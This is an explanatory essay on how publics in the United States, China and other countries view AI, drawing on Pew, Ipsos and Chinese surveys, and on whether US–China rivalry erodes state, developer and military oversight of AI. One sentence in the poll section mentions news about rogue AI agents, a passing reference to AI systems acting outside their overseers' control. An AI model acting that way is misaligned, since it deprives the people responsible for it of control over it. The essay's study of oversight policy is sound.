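# National attitudes toward AI and whether competition between blocs weakens human oversight

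## What human oversight means and how competition could weaken it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to understand, check, correct or stop an AI system, or those who build it. Countries differ in how much oversight their citizens want and their governments require. The United States and China lead in AI and regard each other as rivals. This rivalry could weaken oversight if a government that fears falling behind requires less of it from its own developers and army.

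In November 2026 the US government took two positions that seem to conflict. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of "SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI stands for superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses the word for AI as a whole.

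### Three forms of oversight

A president can hold both positions without contradiction, because different people exercise human oversight in different places.

State oversight consists of the laws, tests, audits and reporting duties that a government uses to check those who develop and use AI. For example, if a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, a regulator with oversight can demand the program's records and order the bank to switch it off if it rejects people unlawfully. Developer oversight is a company's own testing and monitoring of its systems, together with its power to pause or withhold them. A company's testers might find that a new chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine, and its managers might postpone the launch without having to tell the government. Military oversight is the control that soldiers and commanders keep over weapons and over software that advises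 on the use of force. For example, an officer looks at a vehicle that software has marked on a drone's video and can refuse the strike.

The value of that officer's consent depends on how much time and information the officer has. Someone with four seconds and only a red box on a screen to go on will probably press the button. Meaningful human control therefore requires that a person can understand, direct and answer for a weapon's use of force, not merely approve it formally. The Trump administration has not explained what kind of control it has in mind. As Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, a commander might have to confirm every attack, or might only have to approve the operation as a whole. Civilian oversight can also be merely formal, for example if a company employs testers but nobody reads their warnings.

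One form of oversight can grow while another shrinks or stands still. On 3 December 2026, two weeks after the APEC speech, Trump's officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an AI accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. So developer oversight was growing, at least on paper, under a president who had just refused international rules. Whether it makes up for the lack of those rules depends on who can act when a company doesn't want to, and a company can disregard an auditor it hired more easily than a regulator with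 legal powers.

A parliament can also pass strict rules for consumer products and exempt its own army from them. So nobody can check the claim that "oversight is weakening" until the speaker specifies which form of oversight they mean and whether it is weakening in law or in practice.

### Blocs, frontier AI and the arms-race argument

A bloc is a great power, or a group of states that act together on AI. The main blocs are the United States and its partners, China and its partners, and the European Union. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the United States, China and the European Union as rival "digital empires" that compete to set global rules for the digital economy.

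The boundaries of these blocs are loose. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed on 15 November 2026. Cooperating on supply chains does not by itself commit a country to Washington's view of regulation. Blocs can evidently compete to write rules as well as to avoid them. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, and Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* presents the plan as a counter to the United States.

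Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label moves on as developers release better ones. Talk of an AI race mostly concerns these models. Much state oversight concerns humbler things, such as the bank's loan program, and a government that relaxes its lending rules can hardly say that it had to do so in order to build the world's strongest model. (It may say so anyway.)

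According to the arms-race argument, a country must not restrain its AI developers or a rival will overtake it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three premises: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that speed without safeguards makes a country safer. People often state only part of the argument. In the CNBC interview in which he reported the Shenzhen agreement, for example, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In AsiaOne's account of the remark, he drew no conclusion about regulation.

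A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its safeguards because the others have done so or may do so. The argument and the process can occur separately. A minister may invoke China to defeat a bill even though China has not changed its safeguards. Two companies may shorten their testing without anyone mentioning geopolitics.

### From public attitudes to looser rules

If one starts from the public, the claim that competition weakens oversight is a chain of four causal links:

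1. Public attitudes to AI affect national strategy.
2. National strategy affects the rules a country adopts.
3. A rival's progress raises the perceived cost of those rules.
4. The government loosens the rules, or developers and armed forces loosen their practice.

Public attitudes could affect a government's AI strategy through elections, or through politicians' guesses about what voters will tolerate. Governments have a reason to promise speed when the public is hopeful about AI and safeguards when it is anxious. But a government may also set its strategy for military or industrial reasons and inform the public afterwards. Leaders can also influence public attitudes, since people learn what to think about AI partly from them.

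Strategy then has to become law, and it often doesn't. A government can declare safety a priority but pass no law to support it, or announce deregulation but fail to get the legislature to repeal the old statutes.

A rival changes how much officials think they lose by imposing rules. A test that delays a model by three months seems acceptable if nobody else is close, but reckless if officials believe a competitor is two months behind. Those officials may be wrong about the competitor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that China is racing the United States to superintelligence at all. They add that China may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

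To explain why competition leads to less care, Rendall and colleagues start from the premise that highly capable AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and it hinders joint safety research between rivals. If developers believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, even the responsible ones have a reason to cut corners. And when several developers judge separately whether a system is safe enough, the least cautious one decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

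A government can stop such a process within its own country by binding every competitor to the same rule, so that none falls behind by obeying it. No authority can bind both the United States and China in this way, so a race between blocs is harder to stop than a race between companies.

The argument that competition weakens human oversight is based on incentives, and much of it concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. It gives reason to expect looser oversight, but it cannot show that a particular government dropped a particular rule because of a rival. The argument also does not depend on public opinion shaping AI policy. Someone who thinks the public has no influence can still believe that competition erodes oversight, and may then ask whether the public could ever slow that erosion.

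### Other reasons for loosening, and the case for tightening

A government's citing China when it relaxes a rule doesn't prove that China was the reason. Companies that dislike the rule may have supplied the argument. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Abiri gives an earlier example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook's concern was antitrust law, but AI developers now make the same argument against regulation. The argument can serve a company's interests and still be true, and lobbyists who invoke a rival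 may succeed only because officials already fear one.

Ideology is another possible explanation. Some politicians object to regulation or international bodies on principle, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Trump's remarks at APEC fit this explanation at least as well as they fit fear of a rival. He complained of "globalist" rules that would "stifle" the technology, and he described the United States as already the world leader.

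Rules also cost money whether or not a rival exists, and a finance ministry may want to drop an audit requirement because small firms cannot afford it. Other rules work badly. When Chinese regulators issued their final measures for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in 2023, they removed a clause on truth and accuracy that Abiri calls unrealistic. Competition may have influenced them, but even without a rival, regulators have reason to drop a demand that no developer can meet.

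Separating competition from these explanations requires asking whether the government would have kept the rule if it had no rival. Competition is the more likely cause if the government loosens the rule after a rival's breakthrough and only for frontier models. Ideology is more likely if the ruling party promised the repeal years earlier and is cutting environmental and financial rules in the same month. Often several causes work together, and the best available answer may then be that rivalry made it easier for the government to do what it already wanted to do.

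Rivalry could instead make states tighten control over AI. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset has a motive to find out what its developers are building and to keep it from adversaries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This tightens state control over who may use the hardware, but it hardly helps anyone check or stop an AI system once it is running, so it is weak evidence of stronger human oversight.

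In a 2025 submission to the US government, as quoted by Abiri, Anthropic pointed to Chinese progress as background to two requests. It wanted federal agencies to have "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", and it urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

Some people defend racing as a way to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, use the time to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The main question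 is whether a country that is ahead would feel secure enough to slow down. If it would, competition threatens oversight only while the race is close, but a country that never feels secure would keep racing instead of using its lead for safety.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single method can trace how a citizen's opinion leads to the repeal of a law. Surveys across countries can show whether publics differ, but not whether governments respond to them. In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, for instance one that mentions a rival's progress and one that does not, so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the text. This shows how the arms-race argument affects opinion, usually in the few minutes after people read it. Strategy documents record what governments say they want. Researchers can also compare opinion with law to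 measure congruence, the agreement between what a public says it prefers and what its government does, but high congruence does not show whether the public persuaded the government or the government persuaded the public.

Formal models describe competitors' choices mathematically and identify the assumptions under which a race makes everyone less careful. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as a model predicts, but the participants play for small sums and are not military commanders. Military policies and leaders' statements show which limits states are willing to declare, but outsiders can seldom see whether the forces follow them. Cases from 2025 and 2026 offer the most direct evidence of loosened oversight because they involve actual rules and decisions. However, no one can observe how those years would have gone without China, so analysts have to infer the effect of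 competition from the order of events, the documents, and what officials said before they needed a justification.

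## How attitudes to AI differ between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, and the Chinese are among the most hopeful. The polls give little reason to predict from this that the United States will regulate AI and China will not. People in hopeful countries also want regulation, and in China many who welcome AI also fear for their jobs.

### Worry and excitement

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. Its samples outside the United States were nationally representative and included 28,333 adults in total. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

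Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited, according to IT-Online. (The median is the middle percentage when the countries are ranked, so Greece counts as much as India.) About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The share was much lower in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any country, so low concern does not necessarily mean widespread enthusiasm.

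Pew asked again in 2026, this time in 37 places. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 37% were mainly worried about AI and 41% were equally worried and excited. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) divides 36 of these countries by income. Worry was more common in rich countries, where a median of 40% were "more concerned than excited", than in middle-income ones, where the median was 31%. Being "more excited than concerned" was about equally common in both groups, with medians of 14% and 13%.

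Changes over time are easiest to trust within a single country. In the United States, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021, when Pew first asked, to 52% in June 2026, while the share mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%, according to TechSpot (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that concern among young adults has kept rising. Opinion in Britain is similar. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 24% of the public call AI positive for humanity and 39% disagree.

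The market-research company Ipsos finds more positive attitudes, largely because it asks its questions differently. Its annual AI Monitor asks people whether they agree or disagree with a list of statements. The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries from 21 March to 4 April. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reproduces the results. Across all countries, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who said such products make them nervous rose from 39% to 52%.

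Hope and worry can rise together in this way because Ipsos respondents can agree with both statements, whereas Pew asks people which feeling is stronger. The finding that most people see more benefits than drawbacks is therefore consistent with the finding that few are mainly excited. For example, a person may find a chatbot useful at work but fear what it will do to their job.

The table compares six countries on worry, hope and trust. The worry figures are Pew's from 2025, as Axios and IT-Online report them. The hope and trust figures come from Stanford HAI, which draws on a survey by Ipsos and Google for hope and the 2025 AI Monitor for trust.

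| Country | Hope: put advances through AI innovation ahead of protecting industries | Worry: more concerned than excited | Trust: own government will regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53% | about 50% | 31% |
| Italy | 52% | about 50% | 50% |
| Australia | 52% | about 50% | 46% |
| Brazil | 62% | about 50% | 48% |
| India | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| South Korea | 70% | 16% | 46% |

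The hope column measures optimism imperfectly. Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing "science, medicine, and other fields" through AI and using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could still prefer advancing medicine to protecting industries.

Even so, the countries can't be ranked simply from hopeful to fearful. Few Indians were mainly worried, yet India is the only one of the six countries where fewer than half put innovation first. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans but keener on innovation. China, the most important country to compare with the United States, is missing from all three columns.

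### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The American figure in the trust column, 31%, was the lowest of any country Ipsos surveyed. The average was 54%. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were nearly as low, while Singapore reached 81% and Indonesia 76%.

These numbers are sensitive to wording. In Pew's survey of the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Pew asked about trust in the country to regulate AI "effectively", while Ipsos asked about trust in the government to do so "responsibly". Pew also found that 54% of Republicans expressed trust, compared with 36% of Democrats. The president was a Republican, so some of this trust and distrust probably reflected opinions of him.

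Low trust in regulators does not mean that people want fewer rules. When the Civic Health and Institutions Project polled people in all 50 US states in 2025, 41% said that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said that it would go too far, and a third were unsure. Stanford HAI reports that 79% of Ipsos's respondents across 30 countries wanted companies to be required to disclose their use of AI.

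Pew also asked people how far they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, while 34%, 48% and 60% respectively distrusted them. The median trust in the EU was still 48% in countries outside it, so its lead did not come only from Europeans. Within the EU, about seven in ten Germans and Dutch trusted it, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians did. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China.

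A year later, Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 other places and found the opposite order, with medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Most of these places were middle-income. They included Bangladesh, Pakistan, Peru and Ghana, but not Japan, the United States or any EU member. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the result under the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). Pew's two surveys together suggest that China's reputation as a regulator depends on where people are asked, but they do not show that it improved between 2025 and 2026.

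Trust in China to regulate AI may have improved. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that general opinion of China has recently risen and that of the United States has fallen. People's general opinion of a country strongly predicts whether they trust it to regulate AI. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trust it to do so, against 26% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey in 2025, the corresponding figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Presumably few respondents had compared the two countries' AI laws, and most were probably saying how much they liked the country.

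People also distinguish between which country leads in AI and whose models they trust. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that over 90% expected AI to transform the world. In 11 of the countries, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. But respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese ones and then, just behind, American ones, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

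The arms-race argument requires only that people believe a rival is close or ahead, and Public First found this belief even among American allies. People may not hold it firmly, though. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) found that a third of Americans were not sure which nation was more advanced. Distrust was also a poor guide to behaviour, since most people who told Public First they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

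### What Chinese people say about AI

Pew did not poll in China in either year, so the evidence on Chinese attitudes comes from Ipsos, Chinese institutions and a few independent researchers. In 2022, 78% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country, compared with 35% in the United States. By 2025 the Chinese share had risen by 9 points. Chinese respondents were also more likely to expect AI to save them time (78%, compared with 56% across all countries).

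Not every survey puts Chinese optimism so high. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69% of Chinese respondents think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't name the survey. That is still a large majority, but it is nearly 20 points below Ipsos's result, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

The most detailed independent survey covers only students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two leading institutions. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 of them in April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and only 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. Yet 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate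 AI, and 6% disagreed.

Corvino and Li see this combination as distinctive because people in other countries who are optimistic about AI tend to want less regulation. The students' views on regulation, though, were similar to Americans'. In the American polls that Corvino and Li cite, between 55% and 82% of respondents favoured regulating AI, depending on the question. The 55% came from a question about a federal agency that would approve AI as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, a more demanding idea than "regulation".

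The main difference was over slowing AI development. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 35% of the students were in favour and 43% were against. In an American poll by YouGov, 58% to 61% supported a pause. Support was also low in a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, where about 27% of Chinese respondents backed a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. However, 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. These two surveys suggest that Chinese respondents want the state to supervise AI but see no need to stop it.

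The students also had worries about AI, and they most often ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as its top risk. This concern predates chatbots. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) describes a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research in which 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. Among the students, 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They attend two elite universities in Beijing, so their answers shouldn't be taken to represent the Chinese public, but people like them may one day write China's AI rules.

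S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, about the same share as in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users, nearly 80% of whom worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger respondents were more anxious about their occupations. *AI Transition* (2026), from Citi's research arm, found that most Chinese chatbot users were both anxious about jobs and optimistic about new ways to earn money.

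Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks the fear may explain much of China's enthusiasm for AI. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian recounts how China's state enterprises shed more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999. The cuts fell hardest on the industrial northeast. Workers there lost more than a wage, because the state work unit had also provided housing, medical care and a pension. Meanwhile the south-eastern coast boomed, and many people concluded that those left behind had only themselves to blame.

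In the essay, first published in Asterisk, Qian describes the resulting attitude with the anthropologist Xiang Biao's phrase "last bus" mentality, the belief that whoever misses the current opportunity misses everything. People once saw English this way, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone with this mentality will adopt AI quickly and tell a pollster that it is beneficial, whether or not they are glad it exists. Qian cites figures of 95% for willingness to accept AI and 49% for the belief that it will replace jobs, and argues that most poll questions cannot distinguish excitement about AI from the belief that it is inevitable.

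Individual cases fit this account. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) quotes Ma Yong, a packaging designer in Zhejiang whose clients now make their own mock-ups with AI. "To be honest, I am worried," he said, adding that the only way forward was to keep improving one's AI skills. But Qian's essay in Asterisk rests mainly on history and examples, and she grants that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among those who benefited from the 1990s. A survey could test her idea by asking people why they use AI and whether they would prefer that nobody used it. If she is right, many eager users would say yes to the second question.

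Her reading matters for policy because the two kinds of optimist might react differently to layoffs. People who like AI for what it does may put up with some disruption, but those who adopted it for fear of being left behind may turn against it if they lose their jobs anyway. A government that had counted on their support would then come under pressure to restrain AI.

### Why some publics are more hopeful

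Many explanations of the gap start from economic growth. People who have seen technology improve their lives may expect AI to do the same. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. Xinhua attributes Chinese optimism partly to a society used to rapid change. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, points to differences in economic outlook and job prospects.

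Pew's 2026 data partly support this explanation. In rich countries, a median of 55% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries, and 35% compared with 22% expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor. But Pew classifies countries by how rich they are, not by how fast they became rich, and it found that general concern about AI follows national income much less closely than expectations about jobs do. South Korea, a rich country where few people were worried in 2025, fits the growth explanation better than a simple contrast between rich and poor, because its wealth is recent. India fits it less well. Nervousness about AI rose there by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the steepest rise Ipsos recorded, and a country's experience of growth doesn't change in a year. It also isn't obvious that job prospects favour the young in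 China, where Qian puts youth unemployment at close to 17%.

Trust in government may also explain some of the differences. People in Southeast Asia are both hopeful about AI and confident that their governments will regulate it responsibly, while Americans are neither. But the table shows that Australians and South Koreans trust their governments equally, at 46%, even though the share of people worried about AI was about three times as high in Australia. Pew Research Center found that within countries, people excited about AI tend to trust regulators more, including foreign ones. Among Mexicans, 56% of the mainly excited and 32% of the mainly concerned trusted China to regulate AI. China doesn't govern Mexicans, so their trust in it can hardly come from being governed well. Some people are probably inclined to trust both new technology and those in charge of it.

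Evidence is mixed on whether people like AI more when they use it more. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust was higher where use was higher. But Stanford HAI contrasts these findings with data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises with national income. If those data are right, the countries that use AI most include many where people are most worried about it.

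Familiarity with AI hasn't reassured Americans. The share who had heard "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, while concern also grew. Young people tend to know the technology best, but The News International reports that in countries as different as Canada, Sweden, India and Malaysia, adults under 35 are more afraid than older adults that AI will take jobs.

The remaining possible explanation is exposure to job loss. Current AI mostly threatens desk work. In what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% of American workers. This difference in the kind of work people do could explain why people in poorer countries are less likely to expect job losses. However, some of them may just have no opinion, since a median of 34% in middle-income countries were unsure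 about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 22% in rich countries.

Exposure explains the difference in mood between China and the United States less well. If S&P Global is right that about half of internet users in both countries think AI might replace their jobs, people in the two countries have a similar fear but very different attitudes to the technology. South Korea is even harder to explain. Roughly seven in ten South Koreans told Pew in 2026 that AI would lead to job losses, yet only 16% had been mainly worried about AI the year before. People can evidently expect job losses without opposing the technology, perhaps because they expect other people to lose the jobs, or because they think their country cannot do without it.

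Of the four explanations, national wealth has the best support, and it mainly predicts beliefs about jobs and inequality. None of the four explains general worry about AI well.

### Limits of the comparisons

Many of these surveys reached only people who are online. That matters little in Sweden but a good deal in poorer countries, where internet users are younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. In the Melbourne survey, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, which probably inflated the figures for AI use. The survey reports that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls cannot make up for the missing views of people who never go online. Ipsos also runs its AI Monitor online in most countries, so its results for Indonesia, for example, mostly reflect the views of the connected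 middle class.

Ipsos has also changed its list of countries over the years. If it replaced two countries where people are anxious about AI with two where they are hopeful, its worldwide average would rise without anyone having changed their mind. That average, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, rose from 52% to 59%. Increases in countries that Ipsos surveyed throughout, such as Germany (up 12 points) and France (up 10), are stronger evidence that attitudes changed. According to Stanford HAI, Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have included them in its own published reports, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

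Another difficulty is agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement a pollster offers. Ipsos's format encourages this habit, and if it is stronger in some countries than in others, it will look like a difference in opinion about AI. It could also have raised the students' two most striking results, on the benefits of AI and on regulation, since Corvino and Li asked for agreement with a statement each time. But most of the students rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without US–Chinese cooperation, and agreement bias would have lowered the share who did so.

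A respondent can also favour regulation without considering what it might delay, or approve of AI while thinking only of chatbots. Researchers have addressed the first problem with a seven-country conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, and the second with a nine-country survey on military AI.

In China, people may also hesitate to say what they think. The students' answers were anonymous, but to be paid they had to give their ID on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. A student who wondered whether the authorities could link the two had reason to be careful. Corvino and Li think this problem was most likely to affect the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, because the popular answer to each was also the government's position. But they point out that Americans, who risk nothing by disagreeing, support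 regulation in similar numbers.

Caution of this kind would probably affect answers on some subjects more than others. State media have published findings about fear of AI. CCTV co-sponsored the 2018 survey on privacy, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 2025 that 71.59% of its young respondents worried about good jobs and the impact of AI. Chinese respondents therefore seem able to admit that they are afraid for their jobs. It is much less certain that they would tell a pollster the government was handling AI badly, and Ipsos's ranking of trust in government regulation, where the United States comes last, has no figure for China.

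## Polls and survey experiments that set speed against safety

People asked about their hopes and worries can tell a pollster that they want safe AI and also want to beat China. According to the arms-race argument, a country has to choose between the two, so the most useful polls make respondents choose too. In almost every American poll of this kind, more people choose caution than choose speed, but the margin ranges from 17 points to about 60. Much of that variation seems to depend on which downside of caution the question mentions.

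### Control and competition as separate questions

In October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked Americans how important it was for their government to pursue various aims on AI. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers, while about half said it of promoting innovation and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

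Human control was far more popular than competition, but respondents didn't have to choose between them. If 80% rated control highly and nearly half rated competition highly, at least a quarter of all adults must have rated both highly. Their answers don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted. One respondent who had considered that conflict, Utah science teacher Stephanie Stewart, rejected the reasoning "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

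Republicans and Democrats agreed about control and workers, but Republicans were more likely to rate competition with China highly. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Pew Research Center asked only about competition. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% versus 34%). The difference between age groups was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of these answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

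In Pew's polling, the groups more likely to think China was ahead in AI cared less about the United States leading. Among Democrats, 43% thought China was more advanced, compared with 30% of Republicans. Among women, 41% thought so, compared with 31% of men, but men were keener for their country to lead (50% to 36%). These are group averages, so within each group the people who think China is ahead may still be the keenest for the United States to lead. But wanting to lead seems to reflect more than a belief about who is winning, perhaps national pride or a general liking for technology.

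In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026, most Americans thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and had to do so faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Yet they also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop completely.

A person could consistently hold both views by believing that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and still win, though only 12% of Pew's respondents thought their country was ahead at all. A person could also want both countries to slow down, with the United States remaining faster. Or respondents may have answered each question separately, without considering whether their answers conflicted. The poll can't distinguish between these possibilities, which matters because the arms-race argument would hardly trouble someone who wants a joint slowdown but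 might well sway someone who has never considered the conflict.

Some questions do include a drawback of safety rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac published the result on 30 September, in a month full of news about rogue AI agents. The question included no drawback other than delay, so respondents did not have to consider that a rival might use the delay to overtake the United States.

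It is also unclear what people mean by human control. A truck driver in Minnesota who answered the AP-NORC poll brought up the *Terminator* films. Someone afraid of killer robots and someone who wants an official to inspect a bank's loan software could both call human control extremely important. Americans agree much less about who should exercise it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In the CBS News/YouGov poll, people thought companies and government should share the task. A politician could therefore claim public support for control while leaving it largely to the developers.

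### When people have to choose

A question in the Politico Poll was closer to the choice in the arms-race argument. The consultancy Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to Politico's summary, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk.

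The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the 63% down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to mitigate the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. The Blaze classes respondents as left or right by their 2024 presidential vote. The left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and the right by 44% to 40%.

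Goddard's headline attributes the polarisation to fear of China, but the two sides also differ in how dangerous they think AI is. According to totals calculated from The Blaze's figures, 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This 11-point gap is almost as large as the 14-point gap in support for a pause, so different estimates of the danger may explain part of the disagreement about pausing.

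Other pollsters have also made Americans choose between speed and safety, and found far less division. The survey for Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks to the United States and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll asked whether businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes.

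In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI.

| Poll | Does the question name a rival? | Preferred caution | Preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
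| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Foreign adversaries in general | 75% in each party | not reported |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | No | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
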